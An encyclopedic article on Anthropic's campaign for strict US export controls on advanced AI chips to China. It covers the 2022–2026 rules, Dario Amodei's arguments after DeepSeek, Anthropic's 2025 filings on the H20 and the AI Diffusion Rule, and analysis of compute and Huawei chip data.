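# Anthropic's advocacy for strict AI chip export controls on China

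## AI chips, US export rules and Anthropic

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, has urged the US government since late 2024 to keep advanced AI chips out of China and to spend more on stopping smugglers. Nvidia, the main seller of those chips, and the Chinese government both oppose the campaign. Since then, two US administrations have tightened, dropped and reopened the rules, often changing what Chinese companies may lawfully buy.

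Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes much of the public case himself. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) called keeping a lead in computing power through export controls "essential for national security and economic prosperity". When critics accused Anthropic of hostility to freely downloadable models in July 2026, Amodei replied that he objected to chip sales to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models, He's Against Selling Chips* (2026). Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, took the opposite view. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market "is a disservice to our country". China's foreign ministry objected to Amodei's position in September, according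 to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

### What the chips do and who makes them

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models. A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training or running it mostly involves multiplying those weights by other numbers. An AI chip can do many thousands of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. During training, the chips pass batches of text through the model, measure how wrong its predictions are, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. A leading developer repeats this for weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips. The chips must share results throughout, so training speed depends on the links between them as well as on how fast each chip calculates.

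A finished model produces text one fragment at a time, and the chip must fetch the weights from memory again for each fragment. Memory speed therefore often limits how fast the model generates text. A chip can be poor at training and still be very good at generating text, and Nvidia later designed a product for China around that difference.

In the AI industry, "compute" means the computing power available for training and running models, which depends mainly on how many chips a developer has and how good they are. US officials measure a chip's processing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

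Very few firms can produce such a chip. Nvidia designs its chips but owns no factories, so it relies on TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures other firms' designs. TSMC prints its finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. These machines use light to draw patterns on silicon. All three companies spent decades and enormous sums reaching their positions, and Nvidia also benefits because most AI developers already write their programs for its software. Nvidia's nearest American rival, AMD, also relies on TSMC. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the three months to 25 October 2026.

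An export control is a rule that forbids selling a product abroad or requires a government licence to do so. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. They apply to chips from Taiwanese factories because US law also covers certain foreign goods made with American technology.

Chip controls limit what Chinese AI developers can buy this year, while controls on chipmaking equipment limit what Chinese factories can make in later years, and therefore whether developers can find substitutes at home. Chips are easy to smuggle because they are small and sell in the hundreds of thousands. A lithography machine is harder to smuggle because it is about the size of a bus and needs its maker's engineers to keep it running, but Washington needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation to withhold one. A ban on chips alone would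 give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market, which the equipment controls are meant to stop them from supplying.

### The rules from 2022 to the summer of 2025

BIS introduced both kinds of control on 7 October 2022. The chip rule covered processors that combined a TPP of 4,800 or more with very fast links to other chips, including the H100 and its predecessor, the A100. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links, and sold it legally in China. In October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test with limits based on processing performance, both in total and relative to the chip's size, which brought the H800 under the rule.

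Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H100's computing power but faster memory. This makes it weak for initial training but strong at generating text. Further rules on chips and chipmaking equipment followed in October and December 2024, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

These rules targeted China and a limited set of other destinations, and chips kept reaching China through third countries. In its last days, the Biden administration therefore extended licensing to most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out the rule's three tiers.

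The first tier held 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, whose companies could buy freely. The third held countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and BIS would refuse exports to them by default. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Yemen, were in the second tier. Each second-tier country could import chips equivalent to a total of 49,901 H100s through 2027. Companies based there could apply for a special status with a higher ceiling, about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027, if they met security requirements and cut supply ties with China. American cloud companies with a general authorisation had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one second-tier country.

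Small orders were exempt from the country caps. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* gives the limit as 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year, in any number of shipments, or 1,699 H100s by CSIS's conversion. These orders needed a notice to BIS but no licence. Thirty buyers in one country could therefore have imported more chips in a year than the country's cap allowed through 2027. Anthropic supported the rule and asked BIS to lower this threshold.

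CSIS doubted the design for other reasons. The caps counted processing power, so they would allow fewer chips with each new generation. A cap equivalent to 50,000 H100s allowed about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200, the successor then arriving. CSIS expected Malaysia to suffer most, partly because ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was leasing large data centres there. It also warned that countries held a generation behind might build their AI industries around Chinese open models.

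The caps never bound anyone. The Bureau of Industry and Security had given exporters 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement staff to ignore it, according to Morrison Foerster's update to its *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rule legally stayed on the books for another eighteen months, although accounts often treat 13 May as the date of repeal, and exporters could not be sure which parts still applied.

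The government reversed its policy on the H20 more quickly and put much less of it in writing. Nvidia told investors on 15 April 2025 that the government now required a licence to sell the chip to China, and that the company expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion as a result. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the administration assured Nvidia three months later that it could resume shipments. In August the administration began granting licences and told Nvidia that it expected 15 per cent of the revenue, a condition that no published regulation contained. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies in China from buying the H20, and sales were small.

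### What Chinese companies may buy in December 2026

President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 is far stronger than the H20 and one generation behind the Blackwell line, which includes the B200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the terms on 15 January 2026 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, BIS had applied a presumption of denial to such chips, refusing applications unless the applicant could show strong reasons. It now weighs each application on its merits if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

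| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | Against the January 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | below |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | below |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | below |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | just below |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | above |

The seller must certify that the chip is already on sale in the United States, that exports will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from American buyers, and that total shipments to China will not exceed half of its shipments of the same product to American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the seller must list any remote users tied to China or seven other countries. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment.

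These terms fit the H20 badly. It is far below both limits, but Nvidia designed it for China, so half of its American sales is presumably a small number. This has mattered little in practice since the stronger chip became available.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China must first go to America, where the laboratory tests them and the government collects a 25 per cent tariff. A direct shipment from Taiwan would still face a presumption of denial, as would any chip above the limits.

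Companies can also use chips by remote access, meaning over the internet in a data centre in another country, without buying or importing them. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule meant to bring remote access under the same restrictions as physical exports (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since 19 November a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold equals the processing power of about 760 H100s, less than half the Diffusion Rule's allowance for a small order.

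Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. It also finally deletes most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the threshold may change.

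A company with a licence may therefore still ship H200s to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that older Nvidia chips needed no further limits (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*). Huamani and Rugaber also give the most detailed count of licences, from the House Foreign Affairs Committee. By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had asked for. Tencent and its subsidiaries accounted for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. The Pentagon lists both companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

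Far fewer chips have arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then much of the resistance came from Chinese officials, who want to reduce dependence on American technology. In August, Beijing let through the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under its own import licences, and required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

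On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H20 and H200, to China and had included none in its forecast. She said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them to China in the quarter to 25 October. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) and Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) both report her statement. According to Reuters, she did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. The sales made up about 2 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter. At about $25,000 per chip, the price CSIS assumed for the H100, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 chips.

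That is hard to reconcile with another figure from Reuters, which reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to admit them. Perhaps the buyers had not yet paid for most of them, or the estimate is too high. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any chips there have already been exported, and only the Chinese government is keeping them from the mainland. Kress spoke only for Nvidia, and AMD can still ship the MI325X under any licence it holds.

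## Dario Amodei's argument for denying China chips

Amodei had argued against selling advanced AI chips to China for more than a year before Washington allowed sales of the H200 there. He made his case in three texts between October 2024 and January 2025: an essay on what AI could do for the world, a newspaper article for the incoming Trump administration, and a reply to people who thought a cheap Chinese model had made chip controls pointless.

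### A coalition of democracies

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is mostly about subjects such as medicine, poverty and work. In it, Amodei describes "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at once. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei feared what an authoritarian government would do with powerful AI and wanted democracies to have it first. Under his plan, which he and the RAND Corporation call the "entente", a coalition of democracies would secure its own chip supply, expand its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s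 American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. He hoped that the coalition's increasingly isolated opponents would eventually accept the same bargain. The physicist Max Tegmark quoted the proposal at length in a hostile reply, *The Hopium Wars* (2024).

Chips were one item in that plan, but they were the main subject of *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025), published in the Wall Street Journal on 6 January 2025. Amodei wrote it with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They warned that China was using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still import American chips. They wanted such countries to receive chips only if their data centres met verifiable security standards and promised not to help China's AI efforts. They also wanted the government to track exports and keep the largest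 data centres in the United States and its closest partners. Nine days later, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which took a similar approach.

### The argument after DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a model called V3 in December 2024 and a second, R1, in January 2025. R1 worked through problems step by step before answering, as OpenAI's o1 did. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent, partly because investors suspected that good models no longer needed so many chips. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), drew the opposite conclusion. His argument has five steps:

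1. Capability rises with compute. In Amodei's illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent, and a $100 million model 60 per cent.
2. Developers spend efficiency gains on smarter models. If a new method halves the cost of training, a company could reach the 40 per cent level for $5 million. In practice it keeps spending as much as before, or more, because a smarter model is worth so much.
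3. Powerful AI will need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
4. Several American companies will have that many chips. China will have them only if export controls fail, because its own chips will not compete with American ones any time soon.
5. Export controls therefore decide between a "bipolar" world, in which both the United States and China have powerful AI, and a "unipolar" one, in which only the United States and its allies do.

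Amodei did not expect a bipolar world to stay balanced. He thought that even if the two countries had equally capable AI, China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, and its large industrial base would help it take the lead in everything else. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* critically summarized his choice as one between all-powerful American-owned AI and all-powerful Chinese-owned AI.

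Amodei's conclusion depends on how many chips powerful AI requires and when it arrives. If a hundred thousand chips are enough, China can get them despite the controls. If powerful AI arrives in 2040, Chinese factories may be able to supply the millions of chips required.

### Whether DeepSeek-V3 was unusually cheap

DeepSeek reported that training V3 had cost about $6 million, and commentators compared this with the billions that American companies were spending. Amodei objected that this compared the cost of one training run with everything those companies spent. He thought V3 should be compared with a single American model. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and had been trained 9 to 12 months earlier.

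Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year. That is a factor of 2.8 to 4 over 9 to 12 months, which matches his statement that a model three to four times cheaper was due by then. V3 was also weaker than the American models. Amodei estimated that it was about a factor of two behind on the scaling curve, so an American model of V3's quality would have cost half as much. Together the two factors make eight, so V3 could have cost an eighth as much as the American models of a year earlier and still have been on trend.

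If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $48 million, V3's $6 million cost was exactly on trend. If Sonnet cost $30 million, the trend predicted $3.75 million, so V3 cost slightly more than predicted.

The result depends heavily on the yearly rate. In 2020 Amodei's team had published an estimate of 1.68 times a year for better algorithms alone. At that rate the expected saving would have been only about 3.4 times, and V3 would have beaten the trend on either assumption about Sonnet. He had some reason to use a higher rate, since the old estimate left out better hardware and more efficient use of it. Prices had also fallen quickly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after GPT-4, outscored it on almost every benchmark at about a tenth of the price. Prices are an imperfect guide to training costs, but they make a fourfold yearly fall believable.

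Amodei still credited DeepSeek with real engineering advances. In his view, the new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected fall in cost.

### How many chips smugglers could hide

DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, including some that the United States had banned from sale to China. This suggested that chips were getting past the export controls. Amodei replied that the controls were not designed to stop a few tens of thousands of chips, and that larger numbers are much harder to hide.

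Amodei put the cost of 50,000 chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, a million chips would cost about $20 billion and three million about $60 billion. He thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide even $10 billion. The chips are also bulky, since a million of them fill 125,000 servers at the usual eight per server.

If DeepSeek used smugglers, they probably handled much less than $1 billion worth of chips. Amodei relied on SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, which reported that DeepSeek had a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he estimated that it had about 10,000 H100s and said these must have been smuggled or used through a shell company abroad. DeepSeek could have bought the H800s legally before the October 2023 ban, and it could still buy H20s, which Amodei wanted banned as well. At $20,000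 each, 10,000 H100s would cost $200 million, a hundredth of the price of a million chips.

Amodei's argument is a good one about smuggling. Federal prosecutors have since charged a Supermicro co-founder and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China, but even that sum would buy at most 125,000 chips at Amodei's price, and investigators detected the alleged scheme. The argument is weaker about China's total supply, because Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad or buy them under licence. By May 2026, BIS had approved nearly 880,000 chips, close to the million that Amodei thought smugglers could not deliver, although few of the approved chips have reached China.

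### Whether a lead would last

Amodei wrote only that a temporary American lead might become durable, because AI systems can eventually help build better ones. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, explains how this could happen. More compute lets a developer run more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and the improved models then do more of the research.

By Amodei's own cost figures, the lead could be short. If the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold each year, a system that needs a million chips in 2027 would need 250,000 in 2028 and about 62,000 in 2029, which is not much more than DeepSeek's reported stock at the start of 2025. China would not get the full reduction, because some of it comes from newer chips it cannot buy. Even so, on these figures, controls would delay powerful AI in China by a few years but not prevent it.

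The value of a few years' lead depends on what the leading country can do in that time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei compared a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He had been more cautious in a note to *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he expected AI to speed up its own development but thought that factors other than intelligence would eventually limit the effect. North (2025), in *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace"*, objected that authoritarian governments could do great damage with inferior AI, much as terrorists could with a crude radioactive bomb. The swordsmen comparison holds only if a lead in AI quickly becomes a lead in weapons and factories, which is the least tested part of the argument.

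### China's own chip industry

Strict controls may also push China to make its own chips. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes an old dispute between people who want to keep the best American technology at home and people who fear that this encourages rivals to develop something better. Nvidia makes a commercial version of the second argument, saying that Huawei will gain customers if Nvidia sells fewer chips in China.

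Amodei and Pottinger answered that Huawei's Ascend chips were much weaker than Nvidia's and that Huawei could barely meet demand at home. They cited a forecast by ASML's chief executive that equipment controls would leave China 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chipmaking. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, but he called that period "almost irrelevant" because he expected the decisive years to be 2026 and 2027, or 2030 at the latest.

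The evidence since then mostly supports him on the state of Chinese chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. DeepSeek had to delay a model after struggling to train it on Huawei's chips, according to City Journal. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that China's best AI chips were falling further behind, in significant part because of the controls.

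It is harder to know how fast Huawei would have improved without controls. Anthropic points out that Beijing began its main chip programmes years before the controls, so the government's ambition did not come from them. But a Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's chips has less reason to settle for Huawei's, and its orders and engineers would help Huawei improve. Anthropic counters by quoting an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency.

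Amodei's reply therefore depends on timing. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* argues that without a clear path to superintelligence, strict controls may fail while shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. Amodei's forecast has slipped a little. In June 2026 he thought powerful AI was likely if the scaling trend continued for another year or two, until 2027 or 2028. His description of China's position has changed too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he put China "several years" behind in producing advanced chips in quantity. That sounds closer than ASML's 10 to 15 years, though the two estimates may not measure the same thing.

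Progress in AI has nonetheless been fast enough to keep his timetable plausible. With access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the Firefox browser's developers fixed more security bugs in one month of 2026 than in all of 2025.

### Racing and safety

Tegmark criticized the coalition plan on AI safety grounds. He argued that if the West tries to win, China will almost certainly try too, and both will cut corners. He called this a "suicide race" because he expected developers to build human-level AI before anyone knew how to control it, in which case both sides would lose regardless of who finished first. He proposed that each country, out of self-interest, adopt binding safety standards, develop AI tools that people can control, and hold back more general systems until their developers can show they are safe. Governments could then align their standards, as they have for drugs and aircraft.

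Amodei also worries about racing, but thinks a race is most dangerous when it is even. When two countries are level, he told ChinaTalk, neither can slow down without falling behind. A country two years ahead could use six months of its lead to make its systems safe and still be in front. Holding back its rival could give it that lead without reducing the time it has for care, as speeding up its own work would. He therefore saw export controls as a way to ease the conflict between staying ahead and being careful.

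Amodei had less hope for agreements between the United States and China. Congress can bind all American companies to the same rules, but no authority can do the same for the two countries. He understood that American delegations had found little Chinese interest in talks on AI safety. He still favoured trying, and thought that truly convincing evidence of danger to both countries could change the situation.

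Anthropic now argues that safety talks go best when the United States has a large lead. It also doubts that Chinese developers would be careful if they led. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a version of R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8 per cent for comparable American models. These figures do not show whether chip controls would make Chinese companies or officials more willing to cooperate.

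The plan also depends on American developers using their lead to work on safety. They compete with one another as well as with China, so a company that paused for six months could lose its customers to an American rival. Amodei wants a law that binds all of them, and in June 2026 he proposed mandatory outside testing of the most capable models and government power to block a release. Without such a law, American companies would have little commercial reason to use a wider lead over China for safety work.

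A reader who replied to Tegmark suggested that the two men differ mainly over which disaster they fear more. People who think humans will probably lose control of advanced AI want everyone to slow down, while those who fear permanent dictatorship want democracies to develop it first.

### How close Chinese models are in 2026

In January 2025 Amodei judged V3 close to American models 7 to 10 months older. He expected the gap in chips to widen greatly with the next generation of data centres. He also thought several companies could match R1 only briefly, while the training method behind it was new and still cheap to apply. If he was right, Chinese developers should have fallen clearly further behind by now.

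They do not seem to have done so. In May 2026 Anthropic said the best American models were "at least several months" ahead, though it called such estimates uncertain. The figure is a minimum, and Anthropic has a stake in the answer, but it gives no sign that the gap has widened since V3. A single figure also can't show differences between tasks, and comparisons of public models leave out those that developers hold back, such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners.

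If costs fall fourfold each year, as Amodei estimates, a developer with half as many chips as its rival should reach the same level roughly six months later, and one with a third as many roughly nine and a half months later. Amodei guessed that DeepSeek had a half to a third as many chips as the major American companies, so the shortage alone could account for a lag of 7 to 10 months. Anthropic also cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. By the same calculation, the lag would then be about 21 months, within the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes to secure by 2028.

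Anthropic attributes the present closeness of Chinese and American models to talent, gaps in the controls, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models in bulk. Training on these answers saves the companies much of the cost of producing their own data, which is why a former ByteDance researcher quoted by Anthropic called the practice a shortcut. Chinese companies also get compute through gaps in the controls, using smuggled chips and remote access. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres.

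Amodei's account of DeepSeek in January 2025 gave much more weight to efficiency. He said DeepSeek had very talented engineers and a moderately large stock of chips, had made real improvements, and was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies. He took no position on whether it had used distillation. If that description still fits, Chinese companies stay close mainly because good methods spread and costs fall for everyone. American companies also need many of their chips to serve customers, so their advantage in training may be smaller than their advantage in total compute.

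Anthropic replies that efficient methods multiply the value of compute but cannot replace it, and that discovering them takes many chips. It also points to an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" that the country's AI companies depend on.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 offers a better test of the argument than the size of the gap, because Anthropic can read a narrow gap as a sign of evasion and a wide one as a sign that controls work. If Chinese developers stay close by renting chips, they should fall further behind during 2027, provided BIS enforces the rule. If the gap stays the same despite good enforcement, efficiency and distillation become more likely explanations, and chip controls can do less about either.

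## Anthropic's 2025 submissions on the H20 chip and the AI Diffusion Rule

A few weeks after Amodei's essay on DeepSeek, Anthropic began making the same case to the government in formal filings. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked the public what a national AI plan should contain, and Anthropic (2025) replied on 6 March with ten pages on subjects from model testing to electricity. About one page covered export controls, and Anthropic's first request there was for the government to control the H20.

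### The case against the H20

Anthropic conceded that the H20 does worse than the H100 in initial training. But it objected that the chip is very good at generating text, and that the newest training methods depend on generating a lot of it.

In initial training, a model learns from text that already exists. The chip can process thousands of fragments together and use each weight for all of them after fetching it once, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast training runs. In reinforcement learning, the method behind DeepSeek's R1, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or a second model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is text generation, where memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed.

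A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes, all of which the chip must read to write each fragment of text. An H100 can do that about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times, so the H20 writes a single answer nearly a fifth faster, although it has only 15 per cent of the H100's processing power.

The advantage disappears when a chip generates many answers at once, because each reading of the weights then serves all of them. At roughly two operations per weight, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous answers and the H100 at nearly 300, so a busy H100 can produce much more text in total. Long chains of reasoning favour the H20 again, because the chip must also fetch a growing record of each answer so far. Anthropic's claim that the H20 "excels" at this work is fair for some uses but overstated for others. A Chinese developer could also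 use H20s to generate the attempts and its scarcer H800s to adjust the weights.

In a second filing, in April, Anthropic said Nvidia had shipped about 1 million H20s to China in 2024, for $12 billion, and Chinese companies had then ordered 1.3 million more, for $16 billion. Those 2.3 million chips equal about 350,000 H100s in processing power, but about 2.7 million in memory speed. The trade stayed legal because the US limits were based on processing power.

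Anthropic described the new orders as stockpiling ahead of a ban. Some probably were, but the Reuters article Anthropic cited for the 2024 figure linked a jump in orders to Chinese companies adopting DeepSeek's models and needing chips to run them.

The government began requiring a licence for the H20 less than six weeks after Anthropic's March letter, but the timing alone doesn't show that the letter had any influence. The administration reversed the decision in July.

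### Requests on smuggling, enforcement and model weights

Most of Anthropic's other requests concerned the AI Diffusion Rule, the three-tier licensing system due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Anthropic repeated these requests, and expanded some of them, in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which it sent to the Commerce Department on 29 April.

Anthropic wanted any country at high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. The country would have to align its export controls with American ones, act against smuggling, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. In April Anthropic added that these governments should also prevent remote access by China. It also suggested letting second-tier countries with secure data centres move up a tier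 or receive more chips.

Anthropic also wanted to lower the limit on orders that needed no licence, then about 1,700 H100s, or roughly $40 million. In a summary of its comment, Anthropic warned that buyers could make several purchases just under the limit. Since the limit was a yearly total for each buyer, a smuggler would have needed several companies to do this, but shell companies are cheap to set up. Anthropic did not propose a specific new limit, leaving that decision to the committee of four government departments that reviewed export licences.

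Anthropic was similarly vague about funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and did not specify an amount in either filing. It argued that controls work only if they are enforced, and that Chinese shell companies were exploiting overstretched and poorly coordinated American agencies.

Anthropic asked for export restrictions on some model weights for a different reason. Someone who steals a finished model's weights gets the model without needing the chips to train it. Export rules do little to prevent theft, so the March filing also asked for better security at AI companies and for channels through which the companies and intelligence agencies could share warnings. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's own models. That November, BIS deleted the general category for model weights that the Diffusion Rule had created, according to Morrison Foerster.

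Finally, Anthropic asked the administration to keep the Diffusion Rule in force while considering any changes, arguing that Chinese companies would use a pause to stockpile chips. It cited China's imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands, which nearly doubled in the first eight months of 2023, ahead of new restrictions. This is a good argument against postponing a deadline, but it applies less well to dropping a rule altogether, since buyers with no deadline have no reason to hurry. Two weeks later, the administration announced that it would drop the rule.

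### The evidence on computing power

Anthropic cited research by Epoch AI, a group that keeps a database of AI models, as evidence that existing controls were working. Anthropic wrote that American laboratories had been increasing the compute used to train their models about fivefold a year since late 2021, compared with threefold for Chinese laboratories. If both rates continued for three years, the ratio of American to Chinese training compute would grow 4.6-fold.

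Epoch AI had actually found growth of 2.9 times a year for Chinese models and 4.8 times for models from everywhere else, not just the United States. That distinction matters little, because American companies train most of the largest models outside China. The dates matter more. Epoch's preferred trend line puts the Chinese slowdown in October 2021, a year before Washington introduced its chip controls, and Chinese companies could still buy the H800 for about a year after the controls began. If that date is right, the controls cannot have started the slowdown, though they may have prolonged it.

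The size of the difference also depends on the statistical method. A different fit to the data gave growth of 3.5 times a year in China and 4.3 times elsewhere. At those rates, the ratio would grow by a factor of only 1.9 in three years. Epoch had to estimate the compute behind 11 important models from their benchmark scores, but it found that including them barely changed the result.

Chinese models have lagged less in ability than in training compute. On Epoch AI's preferred trend, China needed about two years to reach the training compute the rest of the world had in January 2025. In a separate comparison of what the models can do, Epoch found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14.

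Anthropic also quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who called the chip embargo his company's main constraint. Liang said Chinese companies needed twice as much computing power as American ones to get the same results, and perhaps four times as much after accounting for less efficient use of data. Anthropic took this as proof that controls work. But Liang's figures describe how efficiently Chinese companies trained their models, not how many chips the controls had kept from them. His remark does support the narrower claim that a shortage of chips holds companies back.

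For Chinese hardware, Anthropic compared two generations of Huawei's and Nvidia's chips:

| Chip | Year | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Power (watts) | Trillion operations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | 320 | 350 | 0.91 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 780 | 750 | 1.04 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 |

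Huawei's older chip was slightly more efficient than Nvidia's. Its successor is half as efficient as Nvidia's newer chip, because Nvidia's efficiency improved by 167 per cent between the two generations and Huawei's by 14 per cent. The US government cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories in 2020, so this gap is better evidence for controls on manufacturing than for a ban on selling Nvidia's chips.

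Performance per watt mainly determines the electricity bill. Huawei can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them, and Anthropic acknowledged that Huawei's complete systems could match or exceed Nvidia's on paper. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 of the 910C chips, while the comparable Nvidia system has 72 processors. According to the table, the Huawei system has about 1.7 times the processing power, and its chips together draw 3.3 times as much electricity. A developer with plenty of cheap power could accept the higher electricity use.

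A shortage of chips was harder to cope with. Anthropic cited an estimate that only 20 per cent of Huawei's 910B chips were free of defects when made. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reported that Huawei was aiming to make about 400,000 910B and 910C chips in 2025. Epoch thought this was too few for the largest training runs, particularly as many companies would be sharing them.

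Anthropic forecast from these trends that by 2027, training could cost ten times as much in countries confined to older chips as in countries with current ones. If chips double in power every two years, as Anthropic assumed in the filing, a tenfold gap takes between six and seven years to develop, so the forecast fits a country limited to the A100, released in 2020. China was never quite in that position, since its companies bought H800s until late 2023 and received some H200s in 2026.

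### Whether data centres would move abroad

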